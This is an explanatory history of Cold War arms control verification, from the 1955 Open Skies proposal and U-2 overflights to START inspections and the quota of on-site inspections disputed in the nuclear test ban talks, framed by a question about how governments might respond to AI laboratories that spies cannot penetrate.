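# From Spying to Agreed Inspection in Arms Control, and Whether Secretive AI Labs Could Prompt a Similar Move

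## How can a state know what weapons its rival has?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit, reduce or ban some of their weapons. Such an agreement is of little use to a government that cannot find out whether the other side is keeping it. In the early Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on spying because neither would let the other inspect its weapons. Between 1955 and 1992, Washington and Moscow gradually agreed to let each other check. They promised not to obstruct each other's satellites, exchanged figures on their forces, admitted each other's inspectors to missile bases, and finally signed a treaty opening their airspace to each other's observation aircraft.

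Much of that system has since collapsed. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep respecting the treaty's limits informally. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen that November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but there are still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). AI policy researchers have begun reading the older history, and they ask what governments will do if AI laboratories become so secure that a rival's spies can learn little about the work inside.

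### Why hidden weapons matter

A government that does not know what weapons its rival has must plan for those it might have. Allen Dulles, director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described this problem in his *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (1960). The US government had feared a surprise attack from bases it had not found, with weapons whose strength it could not gauge. Dulles was defending the U-2, a high-altitude aircraft that had photographed the Soviet Union without permission for almost four years. The photographs gave some reassurance by helping to confirm that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers at a much reduced rate. But they also showed that its capacity to produce nuclear material for weapons was still growing, although Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his country could soon cut production.

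American commanders also used the photographs to plan around Soviet air defences and to help bomber crews recognise their targets. Information that reassures one side can therefore endanger the other. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), an account by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, confirms that Moscow feared this.

Ignorance of a rival's weapons also worsens arms races. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a review of theories of why wars start, describes the "security dilemma": a state buys offensive weapons to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and buys more, and both end up worse off. If the weapons also favour whoever fires first, each side has reason to attack early in a crisis. Both problems can arise without secrecy, but secrecy makes them harder to contain because a state cannot show that it has stopped building weapons if nobody can see what it has built.

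Once two states start to bargain over limits, a wrong count does more direct damage. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a sceptical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives an example using the SS-20, a truck-mounted Soviet missile. In the example, the West believes that Moscow has 440 launchers, but Moscow really has 800. If the two sides agree to cut by half, the West expects 220 to remain, but by Dewey's reckoning 400 would. Moscow would keep even more, 580, if it scrapped only the 220 that the West expected to see scrapped. A complete ban removes some of this difficulty, because a single missile found anywhere is then a violation, and nobody has to agree on a starting total.

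### Collecting information and judging it

Monitoring is collecting information, by any method, about what another state is doing. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, instead counts collecting information as part of verification. The distinction is still useful because judging compliance takes more than good sensors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress, analysts first sort and compare the raw data, and political leaders then decide whether an ambiguous activity breaks the treaty and whether it matters.

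No treaty lets a state be certain what weapons its rival has. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch small violations that were politically damaging. The Congressional Research Service found that officials defending a treaty before the Senate made much the same case whichever term they used.

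### From spying to inspection

Monitoring methods differ in how much consent they need from the state being watched. Using human spies and intercepting messages require none. The spying state chooses its targets, limited by whom it can recruit and which signals it can intercept. The target state can arrest the spies or encrypt its messages without owing anyone an explanation. Dulles told the senators that espionage and Soviet defectors had yielded very valuable information, but not enough to protect the United States against surprise attack.

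A state can fly over its rival's territory without permission, as the United States did with the U-2, and photograph places no agent can reach. The intruder again chooses the route, but the rival can end the flights as soon as it can hit the aircraft. Dulles said the CIA had expected from the start that improving defences would limit how long the U-2 could be used. The Soviet Union shot one down on 1 May 1960.

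A state cannot close its skies to satellites as it can to aircraft. The satellite's owner decides where to point the camera. To avoid being seen, the state below has to work under a roof or when no satellite is passing, or else attack or blind the satellite. Satellites are the best-known "national technical means", the term for a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. From 1972 the superpowers promised non-interference, meaning that neither would obstruct the other's national technical means or deliberately hide from them. They never wrote down what "national technical means" covered, and according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, neither pressed for a clear definition. UNIDIR and VERTIC call the term a euphemism for every source a state has, including its intelligence services, although the treaties allow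 such means only in accordance with international law, a phrase meant to rule out espionage.

The remaining methods make up cooperative transparency, in which a state agrees to give its rival information. In a data exchange, each government hands over figures on its own forces and notifies the other when something changes. A government can lie in the figures it provides, but its rival can check them against satellite photographs and, under some treaties, against what inspectors find. In the first eleven months of New START, from February 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

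Under permitted overflight, a state lets its rival photograph its territory from the air. The rival chooses what to photograph within agreed rules, and the host knows that the aircraft is coming and can prepare. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed a version called Open Skies, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and allow unlimited aerial reconnaissance of each other's territory.

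On-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors visit a place on a state's territory under agreed rules, requires the most from the host. Inspectors can read a serial number or look under a cover, which no satellite can do. But UNIDIR and VERTIC point out that "anytime, anywhere" inspection is rarely achieved or even desirable. The host can usually object to individual inspectors in advance. It escorts the inspectors and may shroud equipment unrelated to the treaty, and the rules limit where they go and what instruments they carry. The host can also delay an inspection or refuse it.

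A government that shoots down a spy plane is defending its airspace, but if it turns away an inspector who has a treaty right to enter, it is breaking its word, and other parties may take the refusal as an admission of guilt. But American and Russian inspectors can enter only while a treaty gives them the right, whereas both countries would run their satellites with or without arms control.

Some agreements use the same tools without limiting weapons. They rely on confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that lower fear of attack. Advance notice of manoeuvres, for example, makes a column of tanks less alarming to a neighbour, who has known the date and route for weeks. In Stockholm in 1986, European and North American governments agreed to give one another data on military exercises and to invite observers to some of them.

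### Missiles in silos and missiles on trucks

How far along this range a state must go depends on the weapon. A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds and launches one missile. It is slow to dig, hard to disguise during construction, and impossible to move. An analyst with good satellite photographs can count silos and compare the totals from month to month. This is one reason the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s produced limits on launchers, which the two sides could check from space.

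That method fails for missiles carried on trucks. Two photographs of a missile truck on different roads may show two missiles or the same one twice. Dewey noted that American analysts were counting SS-20 canisters and the sliding-roofed garages that sheltered them, rather than missiles, and that a 56-foot missile could be hidden in any tunnel or moderately sized building. Estimates of spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher, or 440 to 2,200 spares for 440 launchers, which is too wide a range to base a limit on.

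The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required tracking each long-range mobile missile from assembly to destruction. Inspectors posted at the final assembly plant counted missiles as they came out. Satellites could not do this reliably because they did not watch the plant at all hours and analysts could not always tell which vehicles carried missiles. Every mobile missile had a serial number in a shared database. The owner had to give notice at least 24 hours before moving one to another site, report its arrival, and destroy retired missiles by a set procedure. The treaty also limited each side to 250 spare mobile missiles.

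The rules worked together. Suppose the Soviet Union had built an extra missile at a secret plant. The missile would have been of limited use while hidden, because crews need to train with missiles and maintain them. If it went to a declared base, an inspector arriving at short notice might find that its number did not belong there. The Congressional Research Service judged that these rules would not have stopped a determined effort to hide some missiles, but that they made it riskier to mix those missiles into the deployed force.

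The answer can also change over time for the same weapon. New START did without the factory posts. By then the United States had fifteen years of counts, and Russia was adding six or seven missiles a year, where the Soviet Union had added dozens. Even when a missile is in a silo, satellites cannot show how many warheads it carries. In 1987, according to Dewey, American analysts still could not tell whether the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried ten warheads or fourteen or more. START allowed each side up to ten inspections a year to check warhead numbers on deployed missiles.

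### Open and closed societies

The Soviet Union started with an advantage, because much of what its intelligence officers wanted to know about American forces was in print. In April 1955 the New Zealand newspaper Press reported that Eisenhower thought the United States was "telling the Russians too much" (*Revelation of U.S. Secrets*, 1955). Two years later an American government exhibition promoting his inspection plan displayed a map with the name and position of every military establishment that the United States admitted to, several hundred in all, according to *Open Skies for Peace*, an account of the show. In the 1980s Dewey similarly complained that Moscow could check American compliance by following the press, public debate and congressional hearings.

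Nothing comparable was on sale in Moscow. Dulles called the Soviet Union a "closed society" that curtained off great areas and made military preparations in secret. The State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1960) argued that Soviet leaders had almost complete access to open societies while keeping their own tightly shut. Eisenhower, in remarks that Alpha History reproduces, spoke of a Soviet "fetish of secrecy and concealment".

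These officials had a captured spy pilot to explain away, and they overstated American openness. The map showed only the bases that Washington acknowledged, and the CIA had kept the purpose of the U-2 from the American public for years. Still, the imbalance was real, and it complicated any bargain over inspection. Arms control negotiators usually have each side accept the access it demands from the other, but equal access would have helped the United States more. An American aircraft over Siberia could have found whole installations that Washington did not know existed, while a Soviet aircraft over Kansas would have added something to what Moscow could already read.

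### Timeline, 1955–2026

- July 1955: Eisenhower proposes Open Skies in Geneva.
- July 1956: The U-2 makes its first flight over the Soviet Union.
- December 1959: Twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty.
- May 1960: The Soviet Union shoots down a U-2.
- August 1960: The United States recovers its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union.
- August 1963: Washington, Moscow and London sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty.
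- May 1972: The superpowers sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement.
- July 1974: They sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.
- August 1975: Thirty-five states sign the Helsinki Final Act.
- May 1976: The superpowers sign the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty.
- June 1979: They sign SALT II.
- September 1986: Thirty-five states adopt the Stockholm Document.
- December 1987: The superpowers sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.
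- July 1988: INF inspections begin.
- May 1989: President George H. W. Bush revives Open Skies.
- July 1991: The superpowers sign START.
- March 1992: NATO and former Warsaw Pact states sign the Open Skies Treaty.
- January 2002: The Open Skies Treaty enters into force.
- June 2002: The United States leaves the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.
- December 2009: START expires.
- April 2010: The United States and Russia sign New START.
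- August 2019: The United States leaves the INF Treaty.
- November 2020: The United States leaves the Open Skies Treaty.
- December 2021: Russia leaves the Open Skies Treaty.
- February 2023: Russia suspends New START.
- February 2026: New START expires.
- November 2026: The American, Russian and Chinese presidents meet in Shenzhen.

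## Why did the Soviet Union reject Open Skies in 1955, and what did the United States do instead?

The Soviet Union was willing to accept some inspection in 1955. On 10 May, ten weeks before Eisenhower offered Open Skies, Soviet delegates to the United Nations disarmament talks proposed that an international body station observers in each country at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields, where they could notice an army gathering for an attack. Under the same plan, Soviet, American and Chinese forces would each shrink to between 1 million and 1.5 million men, and states would give up their nuclear weapons once they had made three-quarters of the agreed cuts in conventional forces. A Soviet delegate explained the proposals to the General Assembly later that year, in a speech that the United Nations published as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*.

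In July, Soviet leaders rejected inspection from the air, over the whole country, before anyone had scrapped a weapon. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* says Moscow had a settled policy of rejecting international inspection in any form, but the Soviet plan of May does not fit that description.

### From Quantico to Geneva

On the day the Soviet plan appeared, the United States, Britain and France invited Moscow to a summit in Geneva. Washington then needed a proposal to take there. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, gathered a panel of experts at the Quantico marine base in Virginia, chaired by the economic historian Walt Rostow. Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990) reports that the panel believed the United States led in most areas of military power but could lose that lead over the next five years. The panel wanted a proposal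 that would show whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow was not, the United States could start a large military spending programme to stay ahead. The panel thought willingness to accept intrusive inspection would be a good test. Max Millikan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested inspecting from the air, an idea he had picked up at an arms control meeting in Cambridge.

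The panel's report reached Rockefeller on 10 June and recommended two agreements. The first would let the two sides inspect each other's military installations and weapons, with no limits on the weapons until they had learned what inspection could do. The second would let aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes, once officials at agreed control points had inspected and registered them. Eisenhower later took up only the first.

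Some government staff who read the report thought little of it. Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, wrote that it listed tactical moves rather than a strategy, and that many of those moves were well beyond what a summit could deal with. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, found good suggestions in it but thought that unrealistic proposals cancelled most of them out.

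John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and brother of the CIA director, had doubts about the aerial plan. He worried that the president might offer something for its immediate effect that later proved to be against American interests. He also objected to the source of the advice. In his *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Secretary of State and the President’s Special Assistant* (1955), Dulles recorded telling Rockefeller on 12 July that the secretary of state should be the president's main adviser on foreign affairs, and that he did not want to hold the office under a president who got his advice elsewhere. Rockefeller, bewildered, said he would gladly give up his job if there was no real role in it.

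Eight days later, during the summit, no one at an evening meeting in the president's villa argued against the proposal any more, according to Livingston Merchant, a diplomat who attended. The State Department's *July 20, 1955* (1955) reproduces his recollections. The group debated whether Eisenhower should present the proposal alone or inside a longer statement on disarmament. According to Boulden, Dulles changed his mind because the idea offered "drama and substance" without any risk to the United States. The Americans did not warn their allies. Dulles reported in his *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955) that the proposal surprised the British and French, though they seemed to like it.

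### What Eisenhower offered

In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* on 21 July, Eisenhower (1955) proposed two steps that the United States and the Soviet Union could begin immediately. Each would give the other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end". Each would then provide the other with facilities for aerial photography, and the visitors could take any pictures they chose and carry them home to study.

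Eisenhower did not offer to cut any weapons. He argued that inspection had to come first because disarmament agreements without it increased the danger of war. He also admitted that American scientists knew of no inspection method that could establish with certainty that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Open Skies had the narrower aim of guarding against a great surprise attack. A week later, Dulles told the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was sure of escaping a nuclear blow in return. If each side could see the other preparing, a surprise attack would become impossible, and neither side could be sure of escaping retaliation.

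On 30 August, American delegates gave the United Nations disarmament subcommittee a fuller version of the proposal. Each side would list the strength, command structure and position of its land, sea and air forces, including reserves, and the location of every military plant and installation. The two sides would exchange similar kinds of information simultaneously, in stages, so that neither could collect the other's secrets and then withhold its own. Observers stationed with the forces and at key points would immediately check the lists. Each country would use its own aircraft and cameras, with a representative of the host country on board. The plan set no limit on the amount of reconnaissance, but it excluded nuclear weapon designs, which Eisenhower told the council had never been part of the offer.

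### The Soviet reply

Nikolai Bulganin, the head of the Soviet government, chaired the session at which Eisenhower spoke. He said that the proposal seemed to have real merit and that his government would study it. At the buffet afterward, Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin.

Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955). Khrushchev said that the exchange would do nothing for disarmament or security, and would only let each country's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had while armaments stayed as they were or even grew. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, said that as a military man he agreed. Eisenhower, who had known Zhukov at the end of the Second World War,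 said that Zhukov would surely have paid a great many rubles then for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower wanted to show that such photographs were valuable and could reassure people in peacetime, but his example was a commander using them to attack.

Accounts differ on how harshly Khrushchev worded the charge. Bohlen's record describes him as polite and convinced of Eisenhower's sincerity. A week later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower said that Khrushchev had called the plan impractical and primarily a propaganda move. In his 1963 memoirs, Eisenhower wrote that Khrushchev had called it "a bald espionage plot". This wording is the bluntest and the latest, but the substance of the charge is also in Bohlen's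 record and in the telegram Dulles sent on the day Khrushchev spoke, so there is little doubt that Khrushchev made it.

Bulganin soon joined Khrushchev in opposing the plan. In early August he told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography could not give the expected results, because both countries were so vast that anyone who wished could conceal anything in them. His argument and Khrushchev's complaint that the photographs would help American intelligence can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a camera could show the location of an airfield or a steelworks and still miss a weapon under a roof.

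Bulganin set out his government's objections in a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September. He accepted in principle that states should exchange information about their forces, but wanted all states to submit it to an international control organisation. He doubted that the American plan would lead to any reduction in arms, and complained that it omitted forces and installations outside the two countries. This omission mattered because American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases on allied territory, which Soviet flights over the United States would not have photographed.

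Washington gave way on several of these points. On 7 October it proposed extending aerial inspection to other countries, which would have covered its overseas bases. A few days later Eisenhower wrote in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1955) that he could also accept the Soviet ground teams. But in November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that Moscow would consider aerial photography at the final stage of a programme to reduce armaments and prohibit atomic weapons. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both the American and the Soviet inspection plans. The Soviet bloc cast the seven votes against, arguing that disarmament should come first. Khrushchev attacked Open Skies in a speech at the end of that month, and on 1 February 1956 Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower again, declining to join any system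 of aerial inspection.

Eisenhower's second *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1956) responded to the complaint that Open Skies involved no disarmament. He wrote that once air and ground inspection was working well, the United States would be prepared to arrange with other nations to keep newly produced nuclear material out of weapons stockpiles. But the United States still would not limit its weapons until it could check the Soviet Union's, and the Soviet government would not open its territory while American weapons remained. Each side feared making the first concession and getting nothing in return.

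### Bargaining over zones

The talks that followed give a better idea of what Moscow was protecting, because Soviet negotiators began to name places that foreign aircraft could photograph. In November 1956 Bulganin sent Eisenhower a declaration offering to consider aerial photography in Europe within 800 kilometres of either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. Measured from the border between East and West Germany, that zone extended west well into France and east roughly to the Soviet frontier, so the flights would have covered Moscow's allies but almost none of the Soviet Union.

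In April 1957 Soviet negotiators went further and offered some of their own territory. The Americans had proposed a zone covering Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East, and the Soviets enlarged it to take in, by Boulden's figures, 7,129,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union and 7,063,000 of the United States. This was less than a third of the Soviet Union but about three-quarters of the United States. The Soviet part lay far from the country's main industrial regions, while the American part included the aircraft factories of the Pacific coast. Throughout these talks the Americans maintained that two zones of the same size were not equivalent if one contained few military or industrial sites.

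That August the Western powers proposed opening the whole of the Soviet Union, Canada and the continental United States, including Alaska, to inspection. Alternatively, Moscow could choose the land north of the Arctic Circle, provided that it also accepted a zone in Europe. The Soviet government replied on 27 August with its most explicit account of its fears. It charged that American and NATO military chiefs wanted aerial surveys to locate the main Soviet industries and communications hubs, and that their real purpose was to prepare for an aggressive war. It dismissed flights over the barren Arctic as useless and pointed again to its own offer of an 800-kilometre zone in Europe. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957).

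The last attempt came in the Security Council in the spring of 1958. The Soviet Union had complained there about American bombers carrying nuclear weapons across the Arctic towards its territory. The United States responded by proposing an Arctic inspection zone. Ten of the eleven members voted for it on 2 May, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

### What each side wanted

There is good evidence that Eisenhower would have gone through with the exchange. When Khrushchev asked him at the buffet to accept the Soviet ground posts, he replied that he would if Moscow accepted his plan. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev did not answer and "ran out". Eisenhower then repeated the offer in writing. Dulles privately urged the National Security Council not to treat the plan as a propaganda stunt, and Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, already had a team working out the details. The plan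 also caused Eisenhower political trouble at home. Senator William Knowland, a leading Republican, imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft dropping nuclear bombs at the same moment during their "peaceful" flights. Dulles answered that the inspections might need relatively few aircraft.

The case that Open Skies was propaganda rests on how the proposal came about and how Washington used it. The Quantico panel wanted a test that would be useful to the United States even if Moscow failed it. Rockefeller's booklet of advice for the president was titled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". The State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President, President’s Villa, Geneva* (1955) records that, five days before the offer, Dulles wanted the British and French leaders reminded that the summit would not try to settle matters of substance. Afterwards he told the council with satisfaction that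 the meeting had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. Opinion abroad was mixed. In TIME's collection of press comment, *Ike’s Proposal*, a Japanese daily praises the offer as perhaps the greatest recent statement towards a world without war, while the *Hindustan Standard* of New Delhi says the exchange has no practical bearing on peace unless the powers first agree on disarmament.

Eisenhower could have meant what he said and still known that a refusal would embarrass Moscow. Because so much about American forces was already public, the United States would have given up less than it gained, which made it easier for him to be sincere.

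A third reading is that Washington wanted legal cover for spying it already intended to do. The timing fits, since Eisenhower had approved the U-2 in November 1954, eight months before Geneva. The CIA was also looking at satellites, and *Aerial Reconnaissance* (1954), one of its memos, forwarded a recommendation for a small experimental one that September. An undated draft of a presidential letter in CIA files later cited the Geneva offer to explain why the United States would not protest if Soviet vehicles passed overhead and observed its military activity. So American officials did come to use Open Skies to argue that overflight was legitimate, but this does not show that they designed it for that purpose. The U-2 could operate without Soviet consent as long as the Soviets did not know about the flights or could not stop them, and if Moscow had accepted the offer, the United States could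 have taken much the same photographs openly.

The best-supported explanation for the Soviet rejection is fear that aerial photographs would reveal the locations of targets. The Soviet government stated this fear outright in 1957, and the inspection zones it offered kept foreign cameras away from the Soviet heartland. The fear proved justified when American commanders later used U-2 photographs for targeting. The ground posts the Soviets proposed were much less risky in this respect. An observer at an agreed railway junction can report that troop trains are heading west, but learns little about a factory a thousand kilometres away. Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the posts were meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower concluded that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare, and he thought the scheme impractical because it would need so many inspectors.

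The complaint that the exchange was one-sided was fair, since Washington stood to learn more. At Geneva, though, Khrushchev spoke of what both intelligence services would gain. Bulganin complained that the plan left out American bases abroad, but Moscow still refused after Washington offered to include them.

Moscow may also have wanted to hide weakness, though this is harder to show. The Quantico panel believed that the Soviet Union was behind in most respects, which would have given it good reason to prevent an accurate count. Khrushchev later boasted of having numerous intercontinental missiles, a claim that depended on nobody being able to check it. The public statements and American records of 1955 to 1958 contain no admission of this motive, but Soviet officials would hardly have admitted it to the Americans. It probably mattered, and like the fear of being targeted, it would have pushed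 Moscow to reject Open Skies.

### The U-2

After Soviet leaders rejected Open Skies, the United States flew over the Soviet Union without permission, and for almost four years the Soviets could not stop the flights. The U-2 flew at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters, and American planners hoped that it would also escape Soviet radar. It first flew over Moscow and Leningrad on 4 July 1956. A month later, Eisenhower was still writing to Bulganin that he had agreed to ground inspection on the assumption that the Soviet Union would agree to aerial inspection.

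Soviet radar detected the aircraft, but Moscow did not protest publicly because that would have revealed that it could not shoot them down. For a time, both governments therefore kept the flights secret from their own citizens.

The U-2's photographs were most useful for assessing Soviet bombers. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years, and Eisenhower's critics warned of a "bomber gap". The photographs helped show that production was running well below those forecasts. Missiles were harder to assess. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans also began to worry about a "missile gap", and Khrushchev's boasts added to that worry. U-2 pilots photographed missile test sites but found no large force ready to fire. They had covered only part of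 the country, however, so launchers could have been elsewhere. American analysts settled the question in 1961, when they had satellite photographs of far more Soviet territory.

On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers took off from Pakistan for Norway on a route that crossed 2,900 miles of Soviet airspace. A Soviet missile brought down his aircraft near Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Officials in Washington, not knowing that he had survived, said that a weather plane had strayed off course after its pilot lost oxygen. On 7 May Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot, alive and uninjured, and most of the aircraft, including its camera. Four days later Eisenhower acknowledged that he had known about the whole programme and argued that, without an Open Skies agreement, such flights were necessary for national defence.

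Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris within days to discuss Germany and a possible arms control or nuclear test ban treaty. According to the State Department's history, Khrushchev would have gone ahead if Eisenhower had denied knowledge of the spy flights and the United States had apologised. Once Eisenhower had publicly taken responsibility, Khrushchev could not ignore the flights without seeming to concede an American right to spy. He demanded an apology and a promise to stop. Eisenhower would not apologise, and the Soviet delegation left Paris just before the summit was due to begin. Khrushchev decided to wait for the next president. A Soviet court sentenced Powers, the captured American pilot, to three years in prison and seven of hard labour. In February 1962, Moscow traded him and an American student for Rudolf Abel, a Soviet spy.

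Between 1955 and 1960, Soviet secrecy led the United States to build better means of spying, which it had begun doing before Moscow rejected Open Skies. The president could approve spy flights on his own, but inspection also required Khrushchev's agreement. The United States later stopped sending U-2s over the Soviet Union, and by August 1960 it had its first satellite photographs.

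## Why could the superpowers agree to satellites overhead but not to inspectors on the ground?

While U-2s were still flying over the Soviet Union, American, British and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests that would have given foreign inspectors the right to enter Soviet territory. Fallout from tests in the open air had alarmed people around the world, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Before deciding, Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out whether anyone could detect cheating.

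Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a network of 170 control posts, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. The posts would detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The scientists did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when to send inspectors. The three governments stopped testing that autumn, and talks on a treaty opened on 31 October.

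### Explosions and earthquakes

A bomb that explodes in the air scatters radioactive debris, which other countries can collect far away. A deep underground explosion can trap its debris in the rock, so a distant government has to rely on the tremor it causes. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. With clear records from several sides, a seismologist can check whether the first movement was outward everywhere. But when a weak tremor reaches an instrument thousands of kilometres away, background shaking of the ground can drown out that first movement, and the seismologist then cannot tell whether a bomb or an earthquake caused the tremor.

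Alexander Akalovsky, an American interpreter at the talks, recalled that the United States would accept no plan without on-site inspection. His account is in an oral history from ADST (2016), an association that interviews retired diplomats.

The United States soon lost confidence in the Geneva findings. After studying American underground tests from 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and that small earthquakes were more common. Washington announced this in January 1959. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that Moscow would see a breach of faith, and Soviet delegates did dismiss the new data as a diversion. They also rightly challenged the numbers. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several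 years.

In the meantime, President Eisenhower was working from the wrong numbers. In July 1959 his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year were as strong as a half-kiloton explosion, and that the United States would have to inspect all of them to be sure of catching small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

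A tester might also muffle the explosion, a technique called decoupling. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less. In theory, a 100-kiloton bomb could produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. Robert Bacher, a Caltech scientist who reviewed the idea for the government, estimated that hiding even 10 kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. He doubted that anyone would dig one, but he could not fault the theory. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had told officials a few weeks earlier that his agency could fairly easily spot that much excavated earth.

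### Three inspections or seven

At first Soviet negotiators demanded a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the governments instead agree in advance on a yearly number of visits, so that nobody would have to vote on each one. He named no figure but wrote that "no large number would be necessary", because the mere possibility of a visit would have a sobering effect.

The two sides then argued about the number for four years. American officials first discussed 100 visits a year. By May 1960 they had settled on about 20, a fifth of the unidentified tremors they expected each year above magnitude 4.75, which is roughly the strength of a 20-kiloton explosion. The table shows how the positions moved.

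| When | Washington and London | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | about 30 over seven years | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |

Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and Washington followed two weeks later. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of American dealings with hostile powers, lists doubts about verification among the pressures that had weighed on the talks, along with domestic demands to resume testing and each side's wish to look better than the other. In November 1961, according to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three inspections and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

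Khrushchev renewed the offer in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Khrushchev thought his concession would close the deal, but Kennedy saw it as an old Soviet figure and had hoped for a larger one. Kennedy privately allowed his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet delegates would not go above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". The last Western offer in the table comes from *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 news report in the newspaper archive Papers Past.

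A made-up example shows how much the chance of catching a secret test differed between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that instruments record 60 ambiguous tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, of which three are secret tests and the rest are earthquakes, and that inspectors choose at random which to visit. With three visits, the chance that they find only earthquakes is 57/60 × 56/59 × 55/58, or about 86 per cent, which leaves about a 14 per cent chance of visiting at least one test. With seven visits the chance of reaching a test rises to 32 per cent, and with the 20 that Washington originally wanted, to 71 per cent. If the Soviet Union cheated at the same rate for three years, three visits a year would give a 37 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would give 68 per cent.

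Real inspectors would not have chosen tremors at random. The statistician John Tukey was working on ways to pick the most suspicious ones, and American officials expected intelligence reports to help. Kennedy told Khrushchev that an unidentified tremor in a region that rarely had earthquakes would be highly suspicious. Good choices would have raised all of these percentages. But inspectors could reach the right place and still find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. If a tester muffled an explosion well enough, it might never appear among the 60 tremors.

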